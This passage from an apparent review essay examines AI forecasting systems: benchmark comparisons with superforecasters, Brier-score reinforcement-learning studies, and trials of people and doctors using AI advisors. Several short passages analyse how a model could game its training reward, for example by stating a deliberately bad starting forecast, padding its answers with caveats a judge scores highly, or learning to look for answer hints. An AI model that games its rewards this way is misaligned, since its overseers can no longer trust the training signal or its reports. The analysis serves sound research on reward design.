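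The evidence that the agents were too cautious is the improvement across hundreds of questions. One question can't show this, since events with a true chance of 60% happen more often than not. The researchers' other printed example is even less clear. An agent put the chance that César Cielo would keep his world record in the 50-metre freestyle at 98%, then reduced it to 97% "to hedge". Cielo kept the record, but the month in question included the Paris Olympics, where records are more likely to fall, so some of that caution was sensible.

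The size of that improvement also depends on the questions and the model. When Alur and colleagues fitted the formula to an older set of questions instead of using √3, it improved the score by 0.0036, not 0.0064. The system's published score is 0.1076, the same as a plain average adjusted with the formula, so either the published score omits the supervisor or the supervisor's gain disappeared after the adjustment. Platt scaling had almost no effect on BLF, which uses the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cassi doesn't adjust its forecasts because it finds current models already fairly well calibrated.

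Bot developers also limit confidence. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that recalibrating bots' forecasts from two earlier seasons improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. It also reports that among prize-winners in autumn 2025, those who capped their probabilities tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.48). The same bot can benefit from both practices, since it may be too timid on most questions and still lose heavily on the rare one where it misreads the rules and answers 99%. Developers have to check a model's past forecasts to learn which error it makes, so a general instruction to be humble isn't enough.

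### Where AI forecasting stands

ForecastBench releases 500 questions every two weeks, half from prediction platforms and half about data series such as share prices or temperatures. At the start of 2026, superforecasters still led the table, with Cassi and a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 tied for second. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi, the best of them, the p-value for a difference was 0.41. Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, which no AI system had done before.

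"Indistinguishable" means that the data are consistent with equal accuracy or a modest lead for either side. The Institute says its results fit parity better than an AI lead.

In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions at the same time, before anyone knows the outcomes. The table, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), shows how many points per question the bots gained or lost against the professionals.

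| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points has a p-value of 0.935. That implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the tournament doesn't show who is better. Individual professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots together. Combining more bots didn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, presumably because the weak ones outweighed the benefits of averaging.

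A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition open to everyone, and de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, now considers them close to the best humans. De Neufville compares such placings to exhibition results because the entrants aren't in a strict head-to-head contest.

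### The 2024 baseline and the market price

The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions once, in July 2024. The AI systems answered later questions, so the Institute has to estimate how hard each set was, and it acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Teamwork and updating were both associated with better accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, so the 2024 figures probably understate what superforecasters can do.

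This objection applies to ForecastBench but not to FutureEval, where the human forecasters are current and work as a team. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that professionals led "by a large margin", which was true of the seasons up to mid-2025, but the gap had almost closed by spring 2026. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results from it by early December.

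Good Judgment's other main objection is that systems may be copying market prices, which can let them rank well without any independent judgment. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for questions from prediction platforms, and forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

Dominus (2026), in the pseudonymous forum post *The Copier Line*, calculates that in August 2026 a forecaster who always submitted the price shown would have scored 70.93 on ForecastBench's index for these questions. Superforecasters scored 4.67 points higher than that and Cassi 5.67 points higher, while three-quarters of the systems on the leaderboard scored 70.93 or lower.

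Dominus also writes that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price they were given, and that none did better after a correction for testing so many. This overstates the case, because the test compares forecasts with the price on the day they were due, which was more accurate than the ten-day-older price in the prompt. An entry that copied the older price exactly would have done worse than the newer price. A system with web access might have looked up the newer price, but the people running these systems don't publish such details. Without the correction, Cassi and the superforecasters did beat the newer price (p = 0.004 and 0.017), though the superforecasters had also seen the market prices.

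Withholding the price gives a more direct answer. On 76 ForecastBench questions from prediction platforms, the AIA Forecaster scored as follows.

| Information available | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Neither search nor price | 0.116 |
| Price, no search | 0.103 |
| Search, no price | 0.085 |
| Search and price | 0.075 |
| The market price itself | 0.096 |

When the system could search but wasn't given the market price, it did better than the market, so it wasn't merely copying the price. However, the sample is small and the events were in the past. On a harder set of 1,610 questions about politics, economics and technology, the market was more accurate, scoring 0.111 to the system's 0.126 (lower is better). A weighted combination of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts added information that the market's lacked.

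### Whether AOT explains the success

The success of these systems does not show that AOT caused it. Much of their accuracy comes from better models, recent news, averaging and sometimes a correction formula, all of which would also help a closed-minded forecaster. The AIA agents choose their own searches, so they could look only for evidence that supports their first idea, as models often did when Jhaveri and colleagues asked them to discover a hidden rule.

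A simple system can also do as well as an elaborate one. xAI gave Grok 4.20 the question, search tools and a way to run code, then averaged eight forecasts. This system used no sub-questions, supervisor or review against the market, yet it tied with Cassi at the start of 2026. The two systems used different models, so Cassi's extra steps may still have helped.

A good harness, taken as a whole, improves a model's forecasts. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots with custom software beat simple bots on the same model by 5 to 11 points per question, a gain equal to about nine months of progress in the models. Because these five were selected for their results, the gap overstates what a typical harness adds. The evidence on individual practices gives AOT mixed support. Among the winners, those who calculated base rates rigorously tended to score higher. However, in two small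 trials by Metaculus, asking a model to forecast from several different personalities made little or no difference, although it should have produced alternative views.

The experiment closest to a test of AOT comes from BLF. After each search, the agent updates a short record of its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence for and against, and open questions. When Murphy removed the record and let the search results accumulate, the Brier Index fell by 3.0 points, nearly two-thirds as much as it fell when search was removed. On questions from prediction platforms, that corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.065 instead of 0.052.

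Much of what AOT recommends is keeping track of evidence on both sides, and here the model did so as new facts arrived, unlike in the closed-book prompt experiments. But Murphy removed the whole record at once, so the benefit may not come from its open-minded parts. The summary alone could help, because a model can lose track of important facts in a long transcript, and so could having to state a probability after every search. Testing a version that kept the summary and the probability but dropped the evidence against and the open questions would show how much those two parts contribute.

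## Training with rewards for calibration and for open-minded reasoning

Unlike a harness, training changes the model itself. Developers can reward forecasts for matching what happened, or reward a model for accurately stating how likely its answers are to be right, which also works on questions that aren't about the future. They can also have a judge score the reasoning regardless of the outcome, or teach a general disposition by training the model to imitate text that expresses a certain way of thinking. Most published work rewards outcomes or stated confidence, so a model will learn AOT from it only if AOT raises the score.

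### Why a Brier reward favours honest probabilities

Most of these projects use reinforcement learning. The model answers a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make text like the better attempts more likely. With a Brier reward, an attempt that states the probability *p* earns

Reward = 1 − (*p* − *x*)²

where *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the model's true belief is *q*, its expected reward is

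1 − *q*(1 − *p*)² − (1 − *q*)*p*² = 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)²

Only the last term depends on *p*, and it is zero when *p* = *q*. A model with 90% confidence therefore gets the highest average reward, 0.91, by reporting 90%. Reporting 80% or 100% would get 0.90.

The middle term, *q*(1 − *q*), gets smaller as beliefs become more informative, so the same scoring rule also rewards useful search. For the drug with a 60% chance of approval, an honest forecaster expects a reward of 0.76. If an inspection report will move the estimate to 80% (with a probability of 60%) or 30% (with a probability of 40%), reading it raises the expected reward to 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.79 = 0.82, a gain of 0.06. A report that couldn't change the estimate would add nothing to the expected reward, which is consistent with Baron's rule about when to stop searching.

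### What a bonus for doubt buys

Suppose a developer wants the model to sound more open-minded and adds a bonus of *b* × *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50%. The expected reward now peaks where

2(*q* − *p*) + *b*(1 − 2*p*) = 0, so *p* = (*q* + *b*/2) / (1 + *b*)

The table shows the best report when *b* is 0.25, and how much it worsens the expected Brier score.

| True belief | Best report | Cost in Brier score |
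|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.0025 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.0064 |
| 99% | 89% | 0.0096 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.0100 |

Every forecast moves a fifth of the way toward 50%, so one that would have been 100% becomes 90%. The model earns the bonus without looking for any facts or alternatives. If it was already overconfident, its Brier score may well improve, but a correction formula applied afterwards would have the same effect. If it was too cautious, like the models that Alur and colleagues found forecasting 60% when 85% would be right, the bonus makes the error worse.

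A developer would be more likely to have a judge reward cautious wording. The model could then keep its 90% confidence and add caveats that don't match it. If the judge also checks that the wording and the number agree, the model has to lower the number to earn the bonus, so it hedges again.

### Training on questions with known outcomes

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model first on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions and then on about 100,000 questions, most of them written by a program. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date and gave a probability. They used each question only once, because the model could have memorized the outcome and repeated it on a second pass. The table shows results on 1,265 later questions. To calculate the calibration error, forecasts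 are grouped by probability, and the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened is averaged across the groups.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, average of seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 (now outdated) | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Averaging improves any noisy forecaster, so it may account for part of the gain. But another trained version scored 0.192, apparently without averaging. The market was still far more accurate than any of the models.

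The details of the algorithm mattered as much as the reward. A common method called GRPO takes each attempt's score, subtracts the average for that question and divides by the standard deviation. The division removes the Brier score's incentive to report honest probabilities. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model's attempts cluster around 80%. If the event happens, an attempt at 81% scores 0.004 better than one at 80%, and if it doesn't, the higher attempt scores 0.016 worse. The event is four times as likely to happen as not, so the gains and losses cancel out on average and the forecast stays near 80%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gains and losses the same size. Since the higher attempt scores better four times out of five, training then keeps pushing the forecast toward 100%.

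That is roughly what happened. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without the division. One answer included the phrase "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". If answers were scored by counting doubtful phrases, this caveat would raise the score, although it had no effect on the forecast.

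Without the division, the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an answer or wrote gibberish. Turtel and colleagues therefore scored the text as well as the outcome. They deducted reward for these faults and for a missing explanation, and they could add a little for a good one.

Mantic, a forecasting company, trained a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 questions with a Brier reward and no division. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (March 2026), the model's score on unseen Metaculus questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the frontier models of the time. Always saying 50% scores 0 on this scale, and perfect foresight scores 100. The gain means that the probability the model typically gave to the actual outcome (the geometric mean) rose from about 65% to 69%.

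Software had researched each question in advance and put the findings in the prompt. The prompt also told the model to describe scenarios that could lead to the event and combine them into a forecast. Without the research and the scenario tools, training added 3 points instead of 7, and the trained model never matched the untrained model that had both. Thinking through scenarios is part of AOT, but Mantic removed it together with the research, so its separate contribution is unknown.

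Mantic also found training steadier with the Brier score than with the logarithmic score, although both are proper scoring rules. When an event happens, the logarithmic score penalizes a forecast of 0.1% ten times as much as a forecast of 50%, while the Brier score penalizes it only four times as much. A few very wrong forecasts can therefore dominate training with the logarithmic score.

### Letting the model choose its own searches

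In both projects, the model did not choose what it read, so training couldn't improve its search. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, made search part of the training. Their agent, built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, could search the web, open pages and retrieve data series before submitting a probability. A filter removed anything published after the forecast date. The agent trained on 2,113 Polymarket questions, with market prices hidden, and received a reward based on the Brier score.

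On 265 later questions, the trained agent's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. It also submitted forecasts for nearly all of the questions, up from 79%, so the two calibration figures cover somewhat different questions. Its Brier score was 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.273 to 0.286 for three other models, none of them among today's best. A lead of 0.002 on 265 questions could easily be chance, though Afifi and colleagues present these results as beating the frontier. All of these models, including the trained agent, did worse than always saying 50%, which scores 0.25, and the market price scored 0.189. Training made the agent less overconfident, but it did not make its forecasts useful on these questions.

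The agent also learned to search less, and its attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. The researchers call this discipline, and knowing when to stop is part of AOT. But the rules allowed only three searches, so at least some of the attempts it gave up would have failed anyway. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent gave up the least worthwhile searches.

One printed example shows how little an outcome reward constrains the search. The question, asked on 11 June 2026, was whether President Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The trained agent searched for Trump's general policy on Iran and then for the positions of the 2024 campaign. Its notes had an entry for evidence against its current view, but having that entry didn't ensure that the agent found any. The entry read "None identified yet" for four steps in a row, while the agent's estimate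 fell from 15% to 10%. The filter had rejected both pages the agent tried to open. The agent then submitted 20%, and no meeting took place. In training, that forecast would have scored 0.96 out of 1, even though the agent had found almost nothing about the previous two years.

### Rewards for knowing when an answer is right

Forecasting questions resolve slowly, but a model can practise judging its own reliability on any question with a known answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answer questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. In two-thirds of the 20,000 training questions, one or both of those paragraphs were missing, so the model often couldn't know the answer. It stated an answer and a confidence *c*, and earned

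Reward = *x* − (*c* − *x*)²

where *x* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first *x* is there to prevent a trick. With the Brier part alone, a model could earn the maximum by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. With both parts, an answer that has a chance *a* of being right, stated with honest confidence, earns *a*² on average. An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36 and a deliberately wrong one earns 0, so the model always does best with its best answer. The researchers prove that this works for any bounded proper score, as long as the reward for a right answer is large enough. It fails for the logarithmic score, under which the 60% answer would earn −0.07 and the wrong one 0.

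The table compares the two rewards. The new tasks were six other sets of questions, including trivia, mathematics and science.

| Reward in training | Right answers, same task | Calibration error, same task | Right answers, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

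The model rewarded only for correct answers was wrong 37% of the time. Its calibration error was also 0.37, the result of reporting full confidence in every answer. Adding confidence to the reward almost eliminated calibration error on the trained task, with little or no loss of accuracy. On new tasks, calibration error averaged 0.21, less than half that of the model rewarded only for correct answers. The model trained with this reward also sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question on different attempts, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

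Calibration can improve without any change in how a model reasons. Damani and colleagues also trained a second model solely to judge how likely the first model's answers were to be right. The second model's calibration error was 0.07 on the trained task and 0.24 on new ones, nearly as low as with the combined reward, although the first model reasoned exactly as before. Better calibration is therefore weak evidence that a model has become more open-minded.

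Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, applied the same formula to forecasts with no list of options, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. These questions come closer to AOT because the model has to think of the possibilities itself. The researchers generated about 52,000 of them from news articles and used them to train models with up to 8 billion parameters. Rewarding accuracy alone damaged calibration, while using the formula alone discouraged the model from exploring on hard questions. This may be because a right answer given with 2% confidence earns only 0.04, so an unlikely idea that turns out to be correct hardly affects training. The researchers therefore added a reward for accuracy, which raises that figure to 1.04. They report that calibration also improved on standard benchmarks outside forecasting.

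The quality of the questions matters too. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning* reports that the model got worse at forecasting when the researchers left in hints that gave away the answers, probably because it learned to look for hints. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, says that training directly on the generated questions lowered performance.

Some of this research uses "calibration" in another sense. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models to draw random numbers from a requested distribution, such as a bell curve with a given mean. The errors typically fell to between a quarter and a half of their former size, even for kinds of distribution the models hadn't practised. The skill partly carried over to ordinary language. For example, when asked repeatedly for a random city, animal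 or food, one Qwen model gave distinct answers 49% of the time instead of 11%. However, arithmetic reasoning got worse, and so did some models' general ability. More varied answers might help an advisor think of alternatives, but Baldelli and colleagues didn't test that, and their results don't show whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

### Imitating an ideal Bayesian

Training can also show a model how beliefs should change. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) does this with a simulated travel assistant. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose. In one example, the user pays $750 for a nonstop flight of under four and a half hours instead of taking a slower flight with stops for $370 or $100. The choice could mean that the user dislikes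 long flights, stops or both. In the next round, two of the flights have one stop each, and the user pays $80 more to arrive 15 minutes sooner, which suggests that the user cares about flight time.

An ideal Bayesian keeps a probability for each of 624 possible sets of preferences and updates all the probabilities after every choice. After five rounds, it recommended the right flight 81% of the time. The language models did much worse, and most of them barely improved after the first round. Asking them to reason step by step didn't help.

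The researchers then trained three open models to imitate one of two teachers. One teacher had access to the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. The other was the ideal Bayesian, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows how often Google's Gemma 2 9B, trained only on flights, was right in the final round.

| Task | Before training | Taught the right answers | Taught the Bayesian's guesses |
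|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

All three models did better on all three tasks when trained on the Bayesian's guesses than on an all-knowing teacher's answers, although the margin for Qwen on web shopping was only 3 points. A likely reason is that the all-knowing teacher gives answers that can't be worked out from the evidence so far, so imitating it teaches a model to guess confidently. The Bayesian always makes the guess that the evidence supports, even when that guess is wrong. AOT likewise involves judging a conclusion by the search behind it rather than by the outcome.

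The gains were less consistent in a test with 500 real people. Models that had learned from the Bayesian beat those that had learned from the right answers, but they beat the untrained models only in some model families. Most people want predictable things, such as cheaper flights, so an untrained model could do well from the start without learning anything about the person.

A model might imitate Bayesian choices without having anything like Bayesian beliefs. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined this in trained Gemma models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The model trained to imitate a Bayesian made the same choice as the ideal Bayesian 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on the right answers. When it chose differently, it leaned more toward the ideal Bayesian's second choice than its last. The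 researchers could also read the beliefs that Bayes' theorem requires more accurately from its internal activations than from the other model's. When they inserted a different belief about the user, the recommendations partly changed to match.

This is better evidence than a reasoning trace because it links what the model internally represents to what it recommends. The link is partial, though, and Tsvilodub and colleagues found no single layer or word position that carried the effect. The task also covers only part of AOT, since the model is given the evidence without having to search for it and has no earlier opinion to defend. A programmer can compute the ideal update for 624 types of traveller, but nobody can compute it for a question like whether a regulator will approve a drug, so a model has no ideal updates to imitate there. Whether training on the flight task would improve updating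 on such questions is untested.

### Teaching a disposition through examples

Developers increasingly give models a character by training them on examples of how that character talks. They could write examples for an open-minded character and hope that the model learns to think that way. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, show that this kind of training can change far more than tone. They trained ten open models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set expressed one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being capable or incapable. None of the reactions concerned factual questions.

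Trained models' answers moved 14 to 24 percentage points toward the chosen belief on parts of a questionnaire that the training hadn't covered. The researchers then tested behaviour in three of the models. The "incapable" and "capable" versions answered about as many factual questions correctly when they had to answer. But when "I don't know" was an option, the incapable version chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both could answer correctly. It was also 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop trying after being told that an answer was wrong.

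A few hundred examples can shift behaviour that doesn't appear in them, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to train open-mindedness this way. But examples full of lines like "I could easily be wrong" might teach a model to treat itself as incompetent and so withhold answers it could get right. Safer examples would show a character who checks a specific doubt and then commits to an answer.

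A model's questionnaire answers can also change without a matching change in its behaviour. Believing oneself unlovable, for example, had no clear effect on behaviour, and none of the beliefs changed how readily models conformed to others. Wu and colleagues didn't test how the trained models respond to contrary evidence, which matters most for AOT. Training may not be necessary, since stating the belief in a prompt reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model.

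### Rewarding the reasoning itself

None of these models was explicitly trained for AOT. The argument for rewarding reasoning directly is that a single outcome is a poor guide to the reasoning's quality. Suppose one attempt gives a well-supported 80% and another gives 30% based on a rumour. If the event doesn't happen, the first loses 0.64 and the second only 0.09, so training reinforces reliance on the rumour. Such accidents even out over enough questions, but a few thousand may be too few. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding a single outcome can also teach a model to produce reasoning that rationalises that outcome.

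According to *FutureWorld* (2026), the company UniPat AI trains forecasting agents with rubrics that score the process instead of the outcome. *FutureWorld* objects that this puts an extra step between the reward and the real aim, accuracy. The objection is serious because a model can learn to satisfy the rubric without forecasting any better, and judges that favour long or cautious explanations would reward the wrong habits.

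Another test in *Beyond Binary Rewards* provides the best available evidence on how the two kinds of training interact. The researchers had the models answer with and without a written analysis of uncertainty. On new tasks, the analysis lowered calibration error from 0.46 to 0.39 for the model trained only on right answers, and from 0.26 to 0.21 for the model also trained on confidence. Adding the confidence reward lowered the error by 0.18 to 0.20, about three times as much as the analysis did. But the researchers didn't reward the analysis for its quality, and the model also trained on confidence had practised writing it throughout training.

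The researchers also trained one version of the model to imitate 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics. This version had the lowest calibration error on new tasks, at 0.18 compared with 0.25 without the examples, but its accuracy on those tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The researchers suspect that the examples made it forget other skills.

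A more promising way to reward reasoning would be to have the model state a probability before searching, then reward it for how much the search improves its Brier score. However, the model could exploit this by starting with a bad forecast. If it believes 60% but first says 0%, its expected starting Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.60, and it gains an extra 0.36 in reward simply by returning to 60%. Developers could prevent this by taking the starting forecast from a separate, unchanged copy of the model. But the reward for the whole search would then equal the ordinary Brier reward minus a constant, so it would add something new only if developers used it to credit individual steps, such as the search that found the contaminated factory.

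To find out whether rewarding open-minded reasoning adds anything, researchers would need to train copies of one model in three ways: with the outcome reward alone, with a process reward alone, and with both. A judge that isn't shown the outcome should assign the process reward, giving credit for specific, real counter-evidence and a forecast that fits it. Each copy should get the same questions, search tools and total computing power, including what the judge uses.

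The test should use later questions, at least one unfamiliar subject, and both strong and weak arguments against the model's first answers, as in the two-by-two test. If the copy with both rewards beats the one with the outcome reward alone, rewarding the reasoning is worthwhile. If the process reward improves only the judge's marks, the model has learned to write what the judge scores highly. If the outcome reward alone makes the model search for counter-evidence and weigh it well, developers can train AOT without defining it.

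Such a test needs many questions. With 1,265 questions, Turtel and colleagues found that a difference of 0.011 in Brier score between models was barely significant and a difference of 0.010 was not. If the copies differed from one another as much as those models did, researchers would need nearly 3,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.010.

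## What changes in the advice and in people's decisions

A more accurate advisor helps its users only if they take its forecasts into account and act differently as a result. Researchers can therefore measure three outcomes: the accuracy of the advice, the accuracy of the user's judgment after reading it, and the quality of the user's decision. They have measured the first far more often than the other two, and an improvement in one often doesn't lead to an improvement in the next.

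### When a wrong forecast costs something

Suppose flood barriers cost 10 and would prevent a loss of 100. A homeowner should buy them whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%, because the expected loss without them is then more than 10. If the true risk is 15% but an advisor says 5%, an owner who follows the advice buys nothing and faces an expected loss of 15, which is 5 more than the barriers would have cost.

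The table compares this error with three others. The last column gives the amount each adds to the expected Brier score.

| True risk | Advisor says | Owner buys barriers | Cost of the error | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | No | 5 | 0.010 |
| 15% | 40% | Yes | 0 | 0.063 |
| 8% | 12% | Yes | 2 | 0.002 |
| 50% | 9% | No | 40 | 0.168 |

The 40% forecast has about six times the Brier penalty of the 5% forecast, but it does no harm because the owner should buy the barriers anyway. Owners may also only partly follow advice. One who believed the risk was 25% and averages that with the advisor's 5% ends up at exactly 15%, so the bad forecast improves the owner's estimate without changing the decision.

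The Brier score is still a sensible measure for an advisor with many different users. Call the true risk *q*, the forecast *p*, and the risk above which a user should act *t*. Only users whose *t* lies between *p* and *q* make the wrong choice, and each loses |*q* − *t*| as a share of the potential loss. If users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average cost is

∫ |*q* − *t*| d*t* (from *p* to *q*) = (*p* − *q*)² / 2

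or half the Brier penalty. But protection against a disaster is often cheap compared with the disaster, so the thresholds for such decisions bunch near zero. There the score hardly notices errors that matter a lot. Saying 1% when the risk is 3% adds only 0.0004.

Better forecasts can come with a worse result on something the user cares about. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a study of a bakery in which AI support made next-day sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell. One possible reason is that an unsold loaf costs the bakery less than a customer who finds the shelf empty, so the bakery does better by baking more than the best estimate of demand.

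### Forecasters with a careful or a biased assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on forecasting with an AI assistant. In November 2023, 991 adults predicted six numbers for the end of that December, such as the dollar–ruble exchange rate and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea. Each participant could consult one of three randomly assigned assistants. Two used GPT-4 Turbo, now long outdated. One of these was prompted to reason like a superforecaster by starting from base rates, giving the best evidence for and against its estimate, and avoiding both over- and underconfidence. The other was prompted to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast.

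The table gives the average error in standard deviations of the control group's errors, so lower is better.

| Assistant | Error, all six questions | Improvement | Error without the bitcoin question | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | | 0.67 | |
| Superforecaster prompt | 0.68 | 24% | 0.40 | 41% |
| Overconfident prompt | 0.64 | 28% | 0.47 | 29% |

Across all six questions, the two GPT-4 assistants did not differ significantly (p = 0.39). The assistant with the superforecaster prompt did significantly better (p = 0.024) only when the researchers excluded a question about the bitcoin network's computing power, which some participants may have confused with bitcoin's price. The researchers had not planned this exclusion, so the result is more a reason to repeat the experiment than a finding.

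Other questions besides the bitcoin one also gave odd results. When asked directly, the biased assistant overestimated the number of commercial flights by 46%, while the careful one underestimated it by only 4%. Yet people with the biased assistant made smaller errors on that question, and also on one about a stock index, so they can't simply have been copying its answers.

Unlike the control assistant, both GPT-4 assistants could give users a number to start from, which may explain most of the gain. Xu and colleagues also note that the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. It had no group without AI and no group using GPT-4 Turbo with an ordinary prompt. The results therefore support using a capable assistant that gives forecasts, but provide little evidence on whether open-minded instructions add anything.

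Biased advice reduced the accuracy of the group's median forecast more than that of individual forecasts. Excluding the bitcoin question, the median forecast of people with the biased assistant had an average error of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for the control group and 0.11 for the superforecaster group. Taking a median can't remove an error that everyone gets from the same assistant. An organisation that polls ten analysts who all use the same model should expect less benefit from doing so.

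*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a small follow-up study of 77 people, who worked in teams of three but made their own forecasts on Polymarket questions. Only some teams had a language model. Ming afterwards grouped the people on those teams into three styles based on how they had used it.

| Forecasters | Number | Brier score |
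|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check a prior guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone, average of four | | 0.055 |

People who checked a prior guess did worse than if they had always said 50%. Ming's notes suggest that they used the model to support their reasoning instead of challenging it, which is myside bias. Those who argued back and forth with the model nearly matched the market price, at 0.035, and scored much higher on intellectual humility and curiosity.

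The pattern is consistent with AOT, but the evidence is weak. Nobody assigned the styles, two of the groups had only nine people each, and teammates who talk to one another aren't independent cases. People with a model scored about 0.136 on average across all three styles, hardly better than people without one.

Ming also tried an assistant that withheld answers and asked questions to prompt reasoning. Nine of its 30 users reasoned back and forth with it, compared with nine of 42 in the main experiment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who would otherwise have copied an answer did about as well as people with no AI. Users rated their satisfaction 1 to 2 out of 10.

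### Doctors with a second opinion

Medicine has the most relevant trials of AI systems that offer alternatives. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US doctors written cases based on real patients. A customised version of GPT-4 made its own diagnosis, compared it with the doctor's, listed where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticised both. One group of doctors saw the AI's opinion first. The other group answered first, using ordinary reference works and web searches, and then revised its answers after seeing the AI's.

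Doctors who judged the case before seeing the AI's opinion scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing it. Part of that gain came from looking at the case twice, since the researchers compared the same doctors before and after. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Neither group beat the AI alone, which scored nearly 90%.

In an earlier trial with the same cases, doctors who had access to ordinary GPT-4 did not improve significantly. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the difference. They may be right, but the doctors in the later trial also had more experience with AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

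Criticism from an AI can also lead a doctor to abandon a good answer. For the final diagnosis and next steps, the second opinion improved scores in 52 cases and lowered them in 12 (8%). Doctors spent 10 to 12 minutes on each case, and those who saw the AI's opinion first were not significantly faster.

The second opinion was also less independent than it looked. The prompt told the AI to analyse the case before considering the doctor's view, but the AI's own list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it could see them, compared with 3% when it couldn't. A developer who wants an independent check should keep the user's opinion from the model until it has committed to its own. The drawback is that a good doctor's view is also useful evidence. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that such input can push a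 model toward either kind of recommendation.

Doctors with less experience may gain the most. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a model helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. When the model's output was biased, most of the gain disappeared, and having the model reason for longer didn't restore it.

### Over-reliance and when to show counter-arguments

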